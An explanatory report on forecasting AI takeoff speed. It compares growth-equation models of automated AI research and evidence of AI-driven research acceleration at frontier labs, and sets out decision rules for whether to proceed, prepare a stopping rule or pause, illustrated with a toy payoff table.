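# Acting on AI takeoff forecasts when the models disagree and the disagreement cannot be settled in time

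## The decision, the basic terms and a small worked example

AI takeoff is the period in which AI takes over more of AI research and the pace of AI progress changes as a result. Researchers try to predict its speed with takeoff models, which are sets of equations or extrapolations. The predictions range from an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen within months or less, to progress that stays close to its present pace because computing power, data or human judgement is in short supply. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, and the governments that oversee them, have to act before anyone knows which prediction is right.

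Decision-makers can continue frontier development, continue it while building safeguards and committing in advance to a rule for stopping, or stop now. The first option needs no advocate because it is what happens if nobody decides. The best-known advocate of something in between is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI forgoes its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic had therefore sought "a middle way". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be safe to build. By then, the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January,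 according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland would resume development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

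The forecasts contradict one another. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. By their definition, a company reaches SAR when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the influential extrapolations are badly off. Naam estimates that the tasks AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI are 33 times shorter than one common extrapolation implies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden jump, because people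 would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and holds up everything else.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, sorts views on AI takeoff into gradual takeoff, rapid takeoff and a persistent bottleneck. In a rapid takeoff, a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside laboratories and out of public sight. With a persistent bottleneck, a decade or more might separate AI that can do all of AI research from AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A plan that suits one of these two scenarios may be useless in the other.

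People's views on AI policy depend only partly on whether they expect an explosion. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, but he rejects a pause. Narayanan expects no explosion, yet he thinks regulating a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors is more important than regulating how much computing power a company uses.

### Parameter, structural and deep uncertainty

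Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a given model. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which model has the right equations and causes.

The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues contains both. One calculation extends the recent improvement in AI systems' "research taste", roughly their skill at choosing what to investigate, along a straight line. It reaches SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for parameter uncertainty. Two other calculations use different equations. An exponential curve fitted to staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work reaches SAR in mid-2028. The group's full model, in which automation feeds back into the speed of progress, gives a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match the latest estimate of AI's contribution. Allowing for parameter uncertainty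 therefore shifts the central date by two months, while changing the equations can shift it by well over a year. The two-month shift understates parameter uncertainty, because the spread around a central date can be wide even when the date hardly moves. All these calculations come from one team, working in the same week from much the same evidence, and the range grows when the models that sceptics prefer are included.

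It can be hard to tell which kind of uncertainty caused a forecast to fail, because a wrong parameter value and a missing cause can produce the same error. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which by the forecasters' reading implied a factor of about 1.7. The forecasters looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its equations, but reached no strong conclusion.

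The distinction still matters because the two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. An analyst can deal with parameter uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with different numbers. But the model's structure is the same in every run. If its equations leave out a bottleneck, more runs won't reveal it, and the results will look more thorough than they are.

Both terms build on an older distinction. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people can calculate the probabilities, as a roulette player can. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot, even if they can list the possible outcomes. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, treats Knight's "uncertainty" as another name for deep uncertainty.

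Planners now commonly use a broader definition. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the outcomes. By this definition, forecasters who are each confident in their own view still face deep uncertainty as a group if their views differ.

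Takeoff meets every part of the definition. Naam and Lifland disagree about models and probabilities. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how good or bad the outcomes of a given policy would be, and people could disagree about this even if they agreed on every equation in a takeoff model. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. Amodei believes that powerful AI can be built safely and that letting authoritarian states build it first would be a disaster of its own.

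### Why waiting does not solve it

In this report, saying that nobody can reduce this uncertainty means that nobody can reduce it enough before the decision is due. Some writers make a stronger claim. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, uses "irreducible" as a synonym for "deep" and counts intrinsic limits to the predictability of complex systems among the causes. Takeoff may have such limits, but the case for the methods in later sections does not depend on them, because someone who has to decide before the uncertainty can be reduced is in the same position whether or not it could be reduced later.

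The disagreement can probably be settled eventually, because much of the evidence already exists. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a 2026 podcast episode from the research group Forethought, two of its researchers discuss why AI companies hold the data that could answer the main questions about takeoff, and whether they should publish it. According to Sarma and colleagues, this data includes internal measures of productivity and logs of every change to a company's code. Publishing it would help, though perhaps less than hoped. METR was given access to confidential material at Anthropic, and much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. By the end of 2028, it should also be fairly clear whether the forecast of SAR in 2027 was right.

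A company that plans to train a model in January cannot use evidence from 2028. Sarma and colleagues conclude that waiting for consensus is not viable, since the disagreement may last until events resolve it, and on the shortest timelines the most consequential decisions may come before then. A developer that postpones deciding whether to stop keeps developing in the meantime, so it has chosen to proceed for the length of the delay.

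This does not show that a decision maker should assume the worst, since Sarma and colleagues describe harms on both sides. Too little preparation could leave dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards. Too much diverts money from present problems, favours large incumbents that can afford the paperwork, and discourages an unmeasurable amount of research. They also warn that appeals to catastrophic possibilities, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. A decision maker needs a way to weigh these harms against each other without first settling which takeoff model is right.

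### A worked example with invented numbers

The table below is a toy version of the decision, with invented numbers, that later sections return to. Each column stands for a takeoff model, and each entry is the value of an option if that model is right. Higher numbers are better, and a ten-point gain is worth the same anywhere on the scale.

| Option | A: bottlenecks hold progress back | B: steady acceleration | C: intelligence explosion |
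|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Prepare with a stopping rule | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| Stop now | 60 | 65 | 70 |

Under A, Proceed gains the full benefits of AI, Prepare loses a little to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and Stop now gives up a great deal for nothing. Under B, there is time to react, so the benefits of the precautions roughly offset their drawbacks and Prepare scores the same as Proceed. Under C, Proceed ends in disaster. Prepare does much better because the stopping rule takes effect, though late and with some losses. Stop now does best but scores only 70, because a stop forgoes benefits and may not bind everyone else.

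No option is best in every column. Anyone who wants to choose therefore needs a rule for turning three numbers per option into one.

The most familiar rule is to give each model a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right one of the set, and take the weighted average. With equal weights, Proceed scores (100 + 80 + 0) / 3 = 60, Prepare scores (90 + 80 + 55) / 3 = 75, and Stop now scores (60 + 65 + 70) / 3 = 65, so Prepare wins by 10 points. Equal weights can still favor one view, because they depend on how the analyst drew up the list of models. If the analyst had listed two versions of steady acceleration with identical payoffs, the explosion's weight would have been a quarter instead of a third, and Proceed would have tied with Stop now at 65. The section on averaging covers how to choose weights and update them on evidence.

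Worst-case choice doesn't use weights. It picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are 0 for Proceed, 55 for Prepare and 60 for Stop now, so it picks Stop now. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in this spirit in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He says that a driver in thick fog, who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but has no idea where the edge is, should stop the car rather than slow from 90 km/h to 50. That is hard to dispute if stopping sacrifices little, but in the table it sacrifices a lot. Compared with Prepare, Stop now gains five points in the worst case (60 against 55) but loses thirty under A and fifteen under B, and the rule would still pick it however improbable C was.

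Regret is a way of counting such losses. The regret of an option under a model is the payoff of the best option for that model minus the payoff of the option in question. The best payoffs are 100 under A, 80 under B and 70 under C, which gives these regrets:

| Option | A | B | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Prepare with a stopping rule | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
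| Stop now | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |

A decision maker who wants to minimize the largest possible regret chooses Prepare. This rule also needs no weights, but it gives a different answer from worst-case choice because it counts how far Stop now falls short of the best option if bottlenecks hold, which is 40 points. Regret also depends on which other options are available. If Proceed is removed, the largest regret of Stop now drops from 40 to 30, although nothing about stopping has changed.

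Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a stated requirement under as many models as possible. Mowshowitz applies something close to it when he rejects any plan that presumes more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that presumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Which options pass depends on the requirement. At 50 points, Prepare and Stop now pass under all three models, and Proceed passes under two. At 60, only Stop now passes under all three. At 75, Proceed and Prepare each pass under two models, and Stop now passes under none.

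The tie at 75 is worrying because under C, Prepare misses the requirement by 20 points and Proceed misses it by 75, yet both count equally as failures. Prepare wins on the average and on regret, but with these payoffs it never comes first alone on passes, whatever the requirement. Up to 55, Stop now passes as often as Prepare, and above 55 Proceed passes at least as often.

In this example, the rule for choosing can matter more than the forecast. Suppose two forecasters both go by the average score. One gives the intelligence explosion a probability of 10% and the other gives it 50%, and each divides the rest evenly between A and B. Both choose Prepare, which scores 82 against 81 for Proceed under the first forecast, and 70 against about 66 for Stop now under the second. Now suppose two people agree on equal weights, but one goes by the average and the other by the worst case. The first chooses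 Prepare and the second chooses Stop now. Forecasts still matter, because more extreme ones would change the first pair's choices. But people who argue about whether to stop may disagree about the rule, and better forecasting would not settle that.

It may also be an argument about a payoff. The most questionable entry in the table is the 55 for Prepare under C, because it assumes that the stopping rule works. With equal weights, Prepare beats Stop now on the average if that entry is above 25, and on largest regret if it is above 30. To win on the worst case, the entry would have to be above 60. If there is a 5% chance that the company overrides its stopping rule, or applies it too late, and ends up where Proceed does, the entry falls from 55 to about 52 and the results under these three decision rules stay the same. But some people would put losing control of AI far below zero on this scale.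 If it is scored at −1,000, the same 5% chance lowers the entry to about 2, and Stop now wins under all three rules.

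## How takeoff models work and where they differ

Most takeoff models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Depending on the numbers used in the equation, progress slows down, continues at a constant rate or keeps getting faster. The disagreement about takeoff is partly about those numbers and partly about causes that the equation leaves out.

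### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let R be research effort. The equation is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent β, which is positive, describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

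Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. A fixed staff of human researchers therefore makes slower and slower progress.

Automation changes this. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

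A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without more chips or people. If λ is smaller, progress slows. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for 1 + λ − β. Both definitions give r = 1 when λ equals β, but their other values differ.

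If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and after ten doublings of A (a factor of 1,024) the growth rate is 1,024^0.1 = 2 times its starting value. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and after ten doublings the growth rate is 1,024^(−0.15), or about 0.35, times its starting value.

Whether an intelligence explosion packs years of progress into months depends on the initial jump in speed from automation as well as on r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings, which would take five years at the old pace, then take about 7 months if r is 1.2 and about 18 months if r is 0.8. The first year brings nearly thirteen years' worth of software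 progress if r is 1.2, and almost four years' worth even if r is 0.8 and progress slows after the jump. So a government that somehow learned that r was below 1 would still have to worry about the initial jump.

Analysts estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. The inputs are even rougher for language models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times. If research effort tripled each year throughout, r could be anything from about 0.4 to about 2.1. This parameter uncertainty is large enough that the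 same equation can predict either acceleration or a fizzle.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The derivation above assumes that research requires only thinking. AI research also requires experiments, which run on chips, so a thousand times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing better small experiments. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits what the other can contribute.

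*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and λ must exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then have caused an explosion too. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates if σ is above 1, accelerates at σ = 1 only if compute has less than a sixth of the weight, and cannot keep accelerating if σ is below 1.

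These are long-run results, and they make the change at σ = 1 look more abrupt than it is. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. If compute and labour have equal weight and start at equal amounts, the ceiling is 2 times the starting effort for σ = 0.5, but about 100 times for σ = 0.87. In the second case, a sudden supply of AI researchers could still raise research effort many times over before the shortage of chips stopped the increase.

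Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. σ measures how strongly they responded. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that researchers can easily replace chips, so an intelligence explosion is possible.

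They then repeated the estimate with the same data but assumed that a company's research depends on how many near-frontier experiments it can run, rather than on its total research compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The new estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers contributes nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

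Neither number is solid. Whitfill and Wu write that compute and labour were substitutes in every check they ran on the basic version. But one of those checks, which calculates compute prices differently, gives 0.89, about one standard error below 1. Using only the data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out values below 1 either. The sample is only 27 company-years (the periods listed for the four companies add up to 25).

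The frontier version has a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio between the two, so that number never changes in their data. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the regression, which helps to explain why the fit looks nearly perfect. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. The assumed value of a third is also in doubt. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI put 90% of its 2024 research and development compute into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Cunningham's co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, and the group now calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

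The study is still useful for showing how a structural choice differs from a parameter. More data would narrow the estimate of σ, but the answer reversed depending on whether σ was applied to chips or to frontier-sized experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress, though they expect this to be expensive.

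### More researchers or better ones

Another questionable feature of the basic equation is that it treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

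Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks. Each kind has its own version of r, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

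Tadepalli estimates from past trends that the return on capability is 3.45 and the return on efficiency is 1.07. The 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so both conditions could fail. Software progress accelerates by itself in 49% of the simulations. Whether it does depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving: it accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

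The 49% probability of a software explosion accounts only for parameter uncertainty. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments stops the process. A reader who takes the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates seriously should therefore assume a probability below 49%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) handles quality differently, treating coding and research taste as separate skills. Once AI has automated coding, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more valuable. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last, even without more chips. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

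Adding taste changes a model's structure because it gives a company a way around the compute bottleneck. A model without taste cannot represent that route, whatever numbers the analyst puts in. How fast taste improves is then a parameter that is hard to measure.

### Training time, hardware and the wider economy

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. These times add up to 8 months, by which point efficiency would be infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, but the example shows how much the fastest predictions depend on very short cycles late in the process.

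*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a new AI model always takes at least some weeks to train, progress can be extremely fast but can't follow the curve in Forethought's example to the end. Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that training runs need, so the runs might keep getting shorter. The disagreement is structural if a takeoff model leaves out training time, but once training time is included, the disagreement is about the value of a parameter, the minimum length of a run.

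A more serious problem for software-only explosions is that algorithmic improvements may only help with larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which a model's capabilities equal its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its training compute. Once efficiency has caught up with compute, better algorithms do nothing until the company buys more chips, however high r is. Citing work by Gundlach and others, they say that progress has depended on scale, though the dependence is presumably less strict than in the example.

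Models that include hardware and the rest of the economy are more likely to predict explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops are added together, and growth is explosive if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fizzle out on its own, but loops through revenue, chips and data that add more than 0.2 would bring the total above 1.

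In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Feedback loops through factories and investment take longer than loops through code. A software-only model can therefore predict a fizzle while a model of the whole economy, with the same r, predicts an explosion some years later. This difference comes from the models' structure, though the strength of the additional loops is again a parameter.

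### The published models compared

Three more analyses belong in the comparison. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses a model related to the AI Futures Model but simpler, with 8 parameters instead of 33. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends Forethought's earlier analysis. Epoch AI's GATE models AI development and the economy together.

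| Model | Main inputs | Structure | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Trends in coding ability, growth of compute, research taste | Automates coding, then taste, then all AI research; chips and labour are weak complements | Dates of milestones and the time between them |
| METR | Software progress, share of work automated, growth of compute and staff | Chips and labour have σ = 1; people always do some of the work; no separate research taste | Date of 99% automation |
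| Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up, r, distance to the limits of software, losses from parallel work | Growth equation after full automation | Years of progress that fit into one |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency trend, length of tasks AI can do | Separate returns on efficiency and capability; chips fixed | Whether software progress accelerates on its own |
| GATE | Training compute needed for AGI, with the human brain as a guide | Software and hardware research as many tasks, plus effects on the economy | Date of AGI |
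| Cunningham and colleagues | Software progress, research inputs, a general index of AI capabilities | Several feedback loops and possible bottlenecks | Whether progress sustains its own acceleration |

The models in the last column often estimate different things. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI (AI that matches people at nearly everything) in 2034. METR's model has AI automating 99% of AI research in 2032. Forethought estimates that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and is somewhat unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten. Neither date contradicts this estimate, because it is about what follows automation, which could come late and still lead to a fast takeoff. METR says explicitly that its model is about timelines and not takeoff.

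METR and the AI Futures Project use closely related equations. METR lists the differences, most of which look structural, though some of those depend on parameter values. METR writes that superexponential growth, meaning growth at a rising rate, is impossible in its model unless the inputs also grow superexponentially. It says this is because automation approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve and because the model leaves out research taste.

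The structure of METR's model does not rule out an explosion. Late in the process, the share of work left to people shrinks roughly as software efficiency to the power −v, where v is the speed of automation. With staff and chips fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to efficiency to the power αv − β, where α is the return on labour. Growth would therefore accelerate without more staff or chips if αv were larger than β. This never happens in METR's model because its chosen ranges keep αv below 0.24 and β at or above 0.3. Someone who found those ranges too cautious could get an explosion by widening them enough.

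An apparently ordinary parameter can also determine the shape of a model's trend. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter determines whether each doubling of AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, is easier than the last, and therefore whether the trend is exponential or faster than exponential. According to METR, changing this parameter could move the date at which AI automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

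Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating how capable an AI has to be to automate coding. One uses company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for full automation. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation of coding in May 2028.

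The three methods gave similar dates, which is reassuring about the choice of data. But the methods only determine when coding automation arrives, so their agreement is little evidence about takeoff speed. The forecasters differed more than the methods did. Their median dates for automated coding, including adjustments for factors outside the model, ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. In the same update, the model began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

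Forecasters can also use judgement to adjust for what a model leaves out. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 version gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years. Lifland's own estimate was 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. This adjustment may be sensible, but other forecasters can't check the extra 17 percentage points by running the model.

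### The case for a slow takeoff

The simplest argument for a slow takeoff is that r is low. Many sceptics instead point to something the faster models leave out. Cunningham and colleagues give the most systematic account of these arguments, although they don't predict a slow takeoff. They estimate that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration but is getting stronger.

One argument is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. For a while the data would look like the start of an explosion, and r measured then would be misleadingly high. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. Whether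 the spurts become an explosion depends on whether AI eventually learns to improve the slow parts too.

A lack of high-quality data could also hold back AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who hold this view, including Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic of software-only explosions. Others think that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. If so, a shortage of data would matter less. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines somewhat.

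A third possibility is a takeoff that is fast inside AI companies and slow elsewhere. Improvements to algorithms are easy to check automatically, so AI might become superhuman at making them while improving much less at tasks where success is harder to measure. The growth equation could then hold, with r above 1, and still be a poor guide to how quickly the economy or military power changes. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than in general. They allow that the acceleration could spread to other skills, for instance if a narrow system discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

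## Why new evidence has not settled the disagreement

Takeoff models make different predictions, so data on how AI research is going should eventually show which of them are wrong. AI companies and an outside evaluator published a lot of this data in the autumn of 2026. Within two weeks of each other in November, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027, but Naam concluded that real progress was far slower than such forecasts imply.

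### How each camp reads the data

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described this problem before most of the data existed. In July 2025 it held a day-and-a-half workshop for people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected AI to take over most of AI research quickly and become far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas.

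The participants often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. In the explosion picture, AI's boost to research productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and more, and faster research soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate. In the fizzle picture, AI also does more and more of the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next. A third picture comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that speeding up part of a system helps less and less as the remaining parts come to limit its speed. AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still devise research programmes, and people would then limit the overall speed. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

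Toner and colleagues conclude that the disagreement will be hard to settle in advance with evidence, because each camp has a reason to regard contrary evidence as temporary. At the time, frontier models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that the model would catch up once that software improved. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings the next obstacle closer.

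Each reply can be tested, but only by waiting. If nobody has yet observed a serious bottleneck, there may be none, or it may not have taken effect yet. The AI Futures Project's forecasters concede part of this. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies their scenario of a fast takeoff, explaining that they had relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence for a conclusive extrapolation.

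Participants in the workshop had very different views of how likely an intelligence explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that people should start preparing for it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence since then comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

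The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

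The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

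METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If that guess is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old pace, a total speed-up of 1.9 includes a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives about 1.1 if the total is 1.1, and about 2.5 if the total is 2.9. This range runs from AI having barely begun to speed up its own development to the feedback loop already being strong.

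METR did not find AI making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also did not find an obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. To people who expect a slower takeoff, this second finding is weak evidence against their view, because a bottleneck may become visible only when progress reaches it.

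METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The acceleration might be confined to tasks that a computer can grade, while messier work improves more slowly.

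### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI measured something closer to everyday research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

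Someone who expects a fast takeoff will notice that the agents already complete almost half of these tasks without help, while a sceptic will notice that they still fail at the rest, including most of the difficult engineering. OpenAI itself had cautioned in an earlier report of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

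Naam used the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that the best models on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes. (The 33-fold gap mentioned earlier is smaller because it compares results for the same model.) Naam also discusses objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Even the most capable model would fail an impossible task, so just a few of them make 80% success hard to reach.

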